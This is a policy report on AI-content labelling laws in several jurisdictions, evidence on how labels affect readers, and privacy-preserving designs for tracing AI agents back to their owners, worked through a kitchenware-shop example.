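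*AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most others, including a start-up's app built on a rented GPT model. The AI Office can also charge a company that ignores its orders up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. These payments could exceed the 3% fine after 219 days (0.03 × 365 / 0.05 = 219).

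The Commission's guidelines have less legal force and will not be binding even once they apply. The Commission approved their content on July 20, but *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (European Commission, 2026) specifies that they apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not require a particular technology. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on June 10, describes in detail a way for companies to comply.

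Providers that sign the Code agree to mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and texts shorter than 200 tokens need no mark. The metadata must show whether AI generated or altered the item. The provider's name, the AI system's name and the time are optional. A provider may also keep a record of its outputs, but the record cannot replace the marks, and the Code creates no general duty to store prompts. The shop therefore cannot count on a provider being able to link fifty suspicious complaints to one account.

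Signatories must also offer a free detector. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very large numbers of requests if their costs are high. Authorities, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. This could remove an obstacle to measuring whole markets. Google's public detector bars bulk queries, but Google has signed the Code, so a researcher should be able to check a million product photos for Google's marks. Providers may restrict text detectors, which are less reliable, to verified experts.

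By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector. They can adopt a common way to query one another's detectors, add a public "signpost" to each item showing which detector to use, or build a shared detector. Any of these would reduce the need to try ten companies' detectors in turn.

The Code sets no minimum detection rate. Providers must measure their error rates on varied material and test whether marks survive screenshots, translation and deliberate attacks. But *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) points out that common benchmarks do not yet exist, so companies initially rely on their own tests. An authority therefore has no agreed figure for judging a watermark that can be detected in only half of the marked texts in some languages.

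Social networks are another weak point. The Code requires signatories to preserve metadata on material that users feed into their AI systems, but signatories that run online platforms or search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve it on those services. A social network can therefore remove a picture's credential when it makes a smaller copy and still comply with the Code.

Deployers that sign commit to showing a visible "AI" label, either the EU's free icon or an equivalent. On deepfake videos, the label has to appear at the start and after interruptions. Audio deepfakes need a spoken notice or a recognisable sound. For a film or an exhibition, the label can appear in the credits or on the ticket. Garina notes that the rules for artistic works still lack detail.

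### The Code's legal weight and signatories

On July 8, the Commission concluded that the Code adequately covers the duties in Article 50 on marking and labelling. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. Signatories can now use the Code to show that they comply across the EU. The European Commission says companies that choose other methods have to convince each national authority that their methods are adequate.

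But signing a code does not prove that a company obeys the law. Under the Digital Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve them through an implementing act. An authority can still investigate a signatory whose marks do not work.

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on November 18. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on labelling, so 56 had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the marking section. Amazon, Apple, xAI, Midjourney and the music generator Suno are not on the list. Article 50 still applies to them, and not signing does not mean they break it. Signatories of the labelling section include Lufthansa, Bulgari, the European Court of Auditors and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

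### Rules outside the EU

China has imposed broader duties since September 1, 2025. Its rules require visible labels on many AI outputs and hidden labels in the files' metadata, and they prohibit maliciously removing or forging these labels. Users must declare AI material when they post it, and platforms must check what users upload. If a video's metadata identifies it as AI-made, the platform labels it as such. If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the video as possibly AI-made. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the video as suspected AI content.

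The Chinese rules also come closest to connecting an output with a person. The hidden label names the provider and gives the item a number, and older rules require providers to verify their users' identities. A user can ask for output without a visible label, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detector and embed hidden information that includes the provider, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. An October 2025 amendment delayed the Act's start from January 2026 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for large platforms and camera makers. From January 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data that follows widely used standards, and must let users inspect it. From 2028, camera makers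 must give buyers the option of embedding such data in their recordings.

India's rules, in force since February 20, 2026, apply to realistic synthetic images, audio and video. Services that offer tools for making them must add labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the upload if it is synthetic. The government dropped an earlier draft's requirement that labels cover at least 10% of an image.

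South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users that they are using it and to label the output, with clearer notices on realistic fakes. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

| | Material | Who must comply | Must platforms preserve or show marks? |
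|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Text, images, audio and video | Providers and professional users | No, the Code only encourages it |
| China | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | AI services, platforms and people who post | Yes |
| California | Images, audio and video | Large providers, and later platforms and camera makers | Yes, from 2027 |
| India | Realistic images, audio and video | Services with AI tools and large social networks | Yes |
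| South Korea | Output of generative AI | Companies that develop or offer AI | No |

The differences matter most when an item crosses a border. A picture that a European provider has marked with valid metadata may keep that mark on a Californian platform in 2027 but lose it on a platform that serves only Europe.

### Few duties to trace agents

Under these five sets of rules, the kitchenware shop would generally not learn whose agent ordered its kettles. Conventus Law points out that the EU's AI Act does not use the word "agent". The Commission's draft guidelines tried to apply the existing duty to agents. Under the draft, an agent must identify itself as an AI wherever contact with people is reasonably foreseeable, if its provider cannot reliably predict whether such contact will occur. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026)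 reports that the final version also has specific wording on agents.

An agent that e-mails a complaint to a shop's staff would have to disclose that it is an AI, but one that orders through the shop's website may deal only with software, so the duty may not apply. Even when an agent discloses that it is an AI, the notice need not identify its operator or principal.

The AI Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies involved must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses like these, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The logs would make some agents' actions traceable, but an agent that buys kettles is unlikely to count as high-risk.

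In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a voluntary framework that recommends giving agents their own identities and making specific people accountable for them. The clearest binding duties to trace automated actions still come from rules for particular sectors, such as those requiring trading firms to tag their algorithms.

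### How often companies mark and label

*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marks in 38% and adequate visible labels for deepfakes in 18%. The study counted a small app and a large company's generator equally, so the share of marked images among those people made may have been much higher.

Platforms did no better. In 2025, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on sites including Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them. That October, the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was not real, and they had to open the video's description to see the notice. The file carried a Content Credential, so the platforms could have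 recognised it as AI-generated without a detector.

If a platform labels 30% of AI-made posts, a missing label is only weak evidence that a person made the post. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are AI-made and the platform labels 60 of them. Of the 940 unlabelled posts, 140 are AI-made, or about 15%, compared with 20% of all posts.

These tests preceded the European and Californian duties, so they measured voluntary practices. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have added text watermarks, which suggests that Article 50 has changed what large providers do. It is harder to establish whether the marks work well enough. Desyatirikov tried to verify Claude's watermark from outside, but the results were inconclusive. Auditors could learn more by using the detectors that signatories have to give them, but they would still need other methods for providers that have not signed.

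In February 2026, Chinese regulators announced that they had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over half a million items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. This shows that they enforce the rules, but nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these figures without knowing how much AI material people posted.

### What labels do to readers

The Code describes its labels as information about an item's origin, not its trustworthiness, but readers also trust labeled items less. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 people in the US and the UK saw news headlines. The label "AI-generated" made them rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The label "false" had an effect about three times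 as large. Participants tended to assume that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

Labeling a message as AI-generated does not necessarily make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Labeling them as AI-written made no significant difference, although nearly all participants believed the label. Readers may use a label as a clue to whether a headline is accurate, but they can assess an argument's reasons for themselves.

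Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled items. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings. The effect disappeared when some true headlines were also marked as verified. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect for AI labels among more than 1,300 participants in the US and the EU. The labels made people more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled human-made images. They also made people less likely to believe true claims shown with AI images.

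Such mistakes are especially likely while platforms fail to label most AI posts. If viewers expect AI content to be labelled, they are more likely to believe a scammer's unlabelled deepfake. Camera credentials might help in the same way as Pennycook and colleagues' "verified" marks, by giving viewers a reason to treat unlabelled pictures as unknown rather than genuine.

### When most work is mixed

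Labels may lose their meaning once people use AI for part of nearly everything. Some fields are already close to that point. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 89% of biomedical papers had some AI help in the writing. Suppose 890 of 1,000 papers involve AI and 80% of those carry a label. Of the 288 papers without a label, 178, or 62%, would still involve AI. The 712 labels would not help readers much either, because they would cover both a paper with one polished paragraph and a paper that no person had written or checked. Clubic's *IA générative* (2026) reports that Google, when it signed the Code, warned that several AI labels and legal notices on one item could confuse the public.

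The EU's exception for standard editing excludes some trivial cases from the count, but its boundary is hard to draw. A chatbot that turns three facts into two pages clearly falls outside the exception, while one that makes a complaint more polite might fall under it, depending on whether the changes are considered substantial.

More detailed labels could help. The EU provides separate icons for "generated" and "modified" material, and in its user tests these words made the labels clearer. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage providers to record what their system changed, such as an object removed from a picture, and allow detectors to show how much of an item AI made and which parts. The shop could then distinguish a photo of a real kettle with a new background from a photo of an invented kettle. But these details are optional, and a provider may not know what happened to an item before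 or after its own system processed it.

The objection is weaker for deepfakes than for text. If somebody replaces the face in a real video, viewers want to know whether the person shown was there, so it does not matter that a camera recorded 95% of the picture. Readers of an essay or a complaint more often want to know how much thought a person put into it, which a yes-or-no label cannot show.

Statisticians would face the same limit if they counted marks. Once 90% of documents carried one, that share could barely rise, even if people went from using AI to polish their drafts to publishing AI text without reading it.

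## Who should see the records, and what does that cost in privacy?

Records that let a regulator follow an AI agent also let someone follow the person it works for. Engineers can reduce this privacy risk by dividing the records among several holders. A shop can then check that somebody is responsible for an agent without learning who, and only a court can find out the name. Such designs protect people fairly well against shops, advertisers and data thieves, but much less well against a government that can give orders to every holder. Some of them also make fraud across many websites harder to detect.

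### What an agent's records reveal

Suppose a small hotel company's agent asks suppliers for the price of 400 kettles, delivered to a town where the company has no hotel. Anyone who reads the agent's log learns about the new hotel before the company announces it. A patient's agent compares clinics, moves a work meeting and orders tablets, so a reader of its log learns about an illness she has kept from her employer. A dissident's agent translates banned articles and posts them under a false name, and its log links the posts to the account that pays for the agent.

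Deleting names from the log would not always protect the people named in it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that an agent booking one household's appointments reveals which household it is through its activity.

Chan and colleagues warn in their 2024 study of visibility that if agents take over many human activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because everything a hosted agent does passes through one provider, while a person's calls, purchases and visits leave traces with many organisations.

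The most informative records are also the most intrusive. A label that reads only "AI agent" reveals little about the user but doesn't help much in investigating an accident. An investigator can use a full log to reconstruct the accident, but anyone else with access can use it to see what the user did that day. Chan and colleagues would collect more information where the risk is greater, so an agent that trades shares would leave fuller records than one that orders groceries.

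### Who objects, and why

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) warns that anonymous speech could suffer, because people who fear retribution may stay silent if they believe someone can identify them, even if nobody can. By contrast, companies that sell identity systems for AI agents tend to treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*.

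Chan and colleagues worry that a provider that hosts agents, or a government with authority over that provider, could misuse what the logs reveal. Users can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model themselves, but regulators may want to see those agents too. Firms that rent out computing power could look for large deployments of agents, but a handful of firms dominate that market, so they would be monitoring much of society.

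Banks and websites could instead refuse agents that have no identifier from a certified provider. This would put pressure on users to choose a certified provider, even if it kept excessive logs or had no agent that worked well in their language. Small developers without an accepted certificate could lose customers. Chan and colleagues suggest free, automatic certification, like the security certificates that the non-profit Let's Encrypt gives to websites. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, or for businesses but not private users.

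Credentials for people can exclude users as well. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. A hostile government could also refuse credentials to its critics.

Making credentials voluntary only partly solves this problem. Adler and colleagues argue that if trustworthy people have their agents verified, others will become suspicious of unverified agents. They see this as an advantage because it rewards honest users without compelling anyone. But if the dissident keeps her agent unregistered, it will draw the same suspicion as a fraudster's.

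### Names that only a court can unlock

An intermediary can hold the name of an agent's owner and release it only under legal process. China has built a national system of this kind, which its builders describe in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They planned to open it to the public in the third quarter of 2026. It works as follows:

1. The owner passes an identity check, including a face scan, with the Ministry of Public Security.
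2. The ministry sends a second agency, the State Information Center, a reference number for the owner but no name.
3. The State Information Center links this number to the agent's public key and issues a credential.
4. The agent uses the credential to prove to a shop that a verified person stands behind it. The shop keeps the proof, which contains neither the name nor the reference number.
5. If the agent commits fraud, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to look up the name.

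The shop doesn't have the customer's name, so it can't sell or leak it. A thief who copied one agency's database would get either names or agents, but not both. However, the State Information Center can see all of a person's agents under one reference number, so the ministry would only have to answer one request to reveal who owns them all.

The system offers little protection against the state, because both agencies are part of it and the ministry also runs the police. The builders acknowledge that only law and procedure guard against an improper search. The agencies do not tell people that someone has looked them up. Each agency can log its own step, but no outside body can currently combine the two logs, because anyone who did could also link agents to names. The builders say that no country should use such a system unless its courts can restrain the authorities that do the tracing. They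 decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

A lawful search can also lead to the wrong person. Somebody could pay a stranger to pass the face scan once and then link any number of agents to the stranger's identity. Victims, such as a defrauded shop, cannot look up the name themselves and have to persuade the authorities to act.

A cryptographic version could divide the power to reveal a name among, say, five institutions and require any three to cooperate, so one or two corrupt institutions couldn't reveal a name on their own. The builders concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design, but a government might still appoint all five. The EU's digital identity wallet lets users choose what to reveal each time, which helps dissidents but also allows fraudsters to reveal nothing.

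China's wider rules for agents are still developing. *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 traceable identity codes at a conference in Beijing. Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* reports that the country's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but does not yet specify how to authenticate agents.

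### Proof that somebody is responsible

Often a shop only needs to know that a real person stands behind an agent, and that it has not already banned that person. The agent can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. One possible design has four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the person once and signs a credential. The credential contains a secret number that only the person's phone knows.
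2. When the person registers an agent at the kitchenware shop, the phone combines the secret number with the shop's name and computes a hash. The shop uses this hash as the person's pseudonym.
3. The phone proves that it holds a credential with the issuer's signature, and that it computed the pseudonym from the secret number in that credential. It sends neither the credential nor the number.
4. If the person registers again, the phone produces the same pseudonym, so the shop can enforce a ban. At another shop the pseudonym is different, and the two shops cannot match them.

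Credentials can also hold several facts and let the agent show only some of them. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) includes this "selective disclosure" in its model of agent identity. With a suitable proof, the hotel's agent could show that it may spend at least $140 on kettles without revealing its $200 limit. A shop that knew the limit might raise its price.

A shop that relies on this kind of proof has nobody to sue unless an intermediary also holds the customer's name. The proof also hides very little if the customer then pays by card and gives a delivery address.

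### Shorter records, audited searches and totals

Providers can keep less information. A program can check an agent's actions as they happen and block some of them without storing any records. Chan and colleagues mention that, when they wrote their paper, Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept logs for only 72 hours.

Such a short period would have been a problem after the attack on Hugging Face. A 72-hour log of OpenAI's agents would have been empty four days before the two companies compared their evidence. Other harms, such as bias in an agent that hires staff, take much longer to notice.

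A provider could delete the full text after a few weeks and keep a smaller record for longer, containing the time, the account, the type of action and a hash of the text. If a victim had kept a copy of a message, the hash would show whether it was genuine. The provider could no longer read the rest of the conversation, but neither could investigators.

Searches of the remaining logs also need to be recorded. Before each search, an investigator would state the legal basis, the search term and the period. A second official would approve the request, or a judge would if it could reveal a name. The provider's software would return only the matching entries and record the request in a file that neither the investigator nor the provider could change. An outside auditor could check a sample and publish the number of searches. The auditor would notice if a police force with permission to search for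 murder suspects ran 3,000 searches in a year with ten murders. Audits cannot undo an improper search, but they make it harder for officials to quietly extend their powers to minor offences.

Totals are enough to answer many questions, but even a total can expose someone. Suppose a clinic reports that 41 patients used agents to book addiction treatment, then reports 40 after one patient moves away. A neighbour who knows about the move can guess that the person who left was one of the 41. Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures before publication. If each patient counts once, noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2 usually changes the total by only a few patients. One patient's presence then changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. An error of three hardly matters in a national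 total of 12,000, but it makes a total of four useless. Each further release about the same patients reveals a little more, so the clinic cannot safely publish new figures every day.

### Certifying people instead of AIs

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Fraudsters have no reason to label their AIs, but honest people may be willing to prove that they are human. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and nobody can use it to link the person's activities on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites share their data. The credentials rely on the fact that AI cannot pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

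The best-known system is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, which is working with Cloudflare on agent delegation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded Tools for Humanity. Some researchers who worked on *Personhood credentials* were at OpenAI, though the paper endorses no particular system. A device called the Orb scans a person's iris and turns the scan into a code. The system divides the code among several computers, which together can check whether the code is new, according to Biometric Update.

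In 2026, World extended World ID to AI agents through a toolkit called AgentKit. One person can lend their World ID to several agents, and websites can recognise that these agents share an owner, according to U.Today's *World Launches AgentKit Beta to Bring Human Identity Verification to AI Agents*. Unchained reports that the toolkit now supports agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In October, World launched tools for banks that include checks on AI agents, according to Singal (2026) in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

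World ID already controls access to some things people want. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand* reports that reserved tickets for the singer Ricardo Arjona's November concerts in Guatemala went only to people with a World ID. But the company behind World ID has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). It has also faced bans or other regulatory action in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*.

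### Why people can lend a credential to an AI

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that the person is typing. Someone can open an account with a credential and then give an AI the password. AgentKit gives people an official, visible way to lend their credentials to AI agents. Tools for Humanity's product chief compares this to giving someone power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. Other people will lend their credentials secretly. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI, if websites do not limit how often each credential can be used.

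Limits make this kind of fraud more expensive. Suppose a fraudster wants to post 1,000 false toaster reviews and the shop allows each credential one account and one review. The fraudster then needs 1,000 lenders, and if each charges $5, the reviews cost $5,000 instead of almost nothing. But Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one can control who takes part. If the shop accepts credentials from four issuers, each lender can open four accounts, so the fraudster needs only 250 lenders and the cost falls to $1,250.

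Issuers can require people to verify again periodically. This makes it harder to sell a credential permanently, but it inconveniences honest users, and someone who lends out a credential can verify again and charge the borrower again. According to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*, reports in 2023, before World's public launch, alleged that fraudsters were buying iris scans to register for it.

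For the same reason, counting credentials would not tell the shop how many of its reviews an AI wrote.

### Who sees what in one log entry

Suppose Anna's AI agent posts a review at 10:02 saying that a toaster caught fire. Anna works for the manufacturer and fears for her job. The manufacturer says the review is false and wants the name of the agent's owner.

A workable design could combine several of these methods. The agent sends the review with a proof that a verified person is responsible, a pseudonym specific to this shop, and an encrypted reference number. Only an independent identity company can decrypt the number and match it to Anna's name. The agent's provider keeps her instructions and the activity log.

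| Who | What they see | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| The shop (the counterparty) | The review, the fact that an agent posted it, the proof and the pseudonym | Nothing |
| The consumer protection regulator | The time, product, model version and pseudonym for each review that an agent posted, but no names or instructions | Legal authority over online reviews, with a record of every search |
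| A court | Anna's name and the part of the agent's log about this review | Evidence that the review is probably unlawful |
| A researcher | Answers to approved questions, such as how many agents' reviews mention fires, but no individual log entries | Approval of the project and each question |
| The public | The review, its "posted by an agent" label and quarterly totals with noise | Nothing |

The manufacturer would have to persuade a judge before anyone decrypted the number. If the judge agreed, the identity company would supply the name and the provider would supply the instructions. The instructions might show that Anna described a real fire, or that she asked the agent to invent one. If the judge refused, the manufacturer would learn only what the public knows.

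Under this design, the shop, the regulator and anyone who steals their data no longer routinely see Anna's name. The provider still has her instructions and probably her payment details. She could avoid the provider by running a model at home, but then the court might find no log. A government that could order both the provider and the identity company to cooperate could still identify her without a fair hearing. Someone without an accepted credential could not post the review unless the shop allowed reviews marked as unverified.

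The separate pseudonyms also protect some dishonest reviewers. A person whose agent posts one false review at each of forty shops looks like forty people to the regulator. The identity company could decrypt the forty reference numbers and report that they belong to one person, without giving the name. But if it did this routinely, it would build a record of everybody's reviews at every shop.
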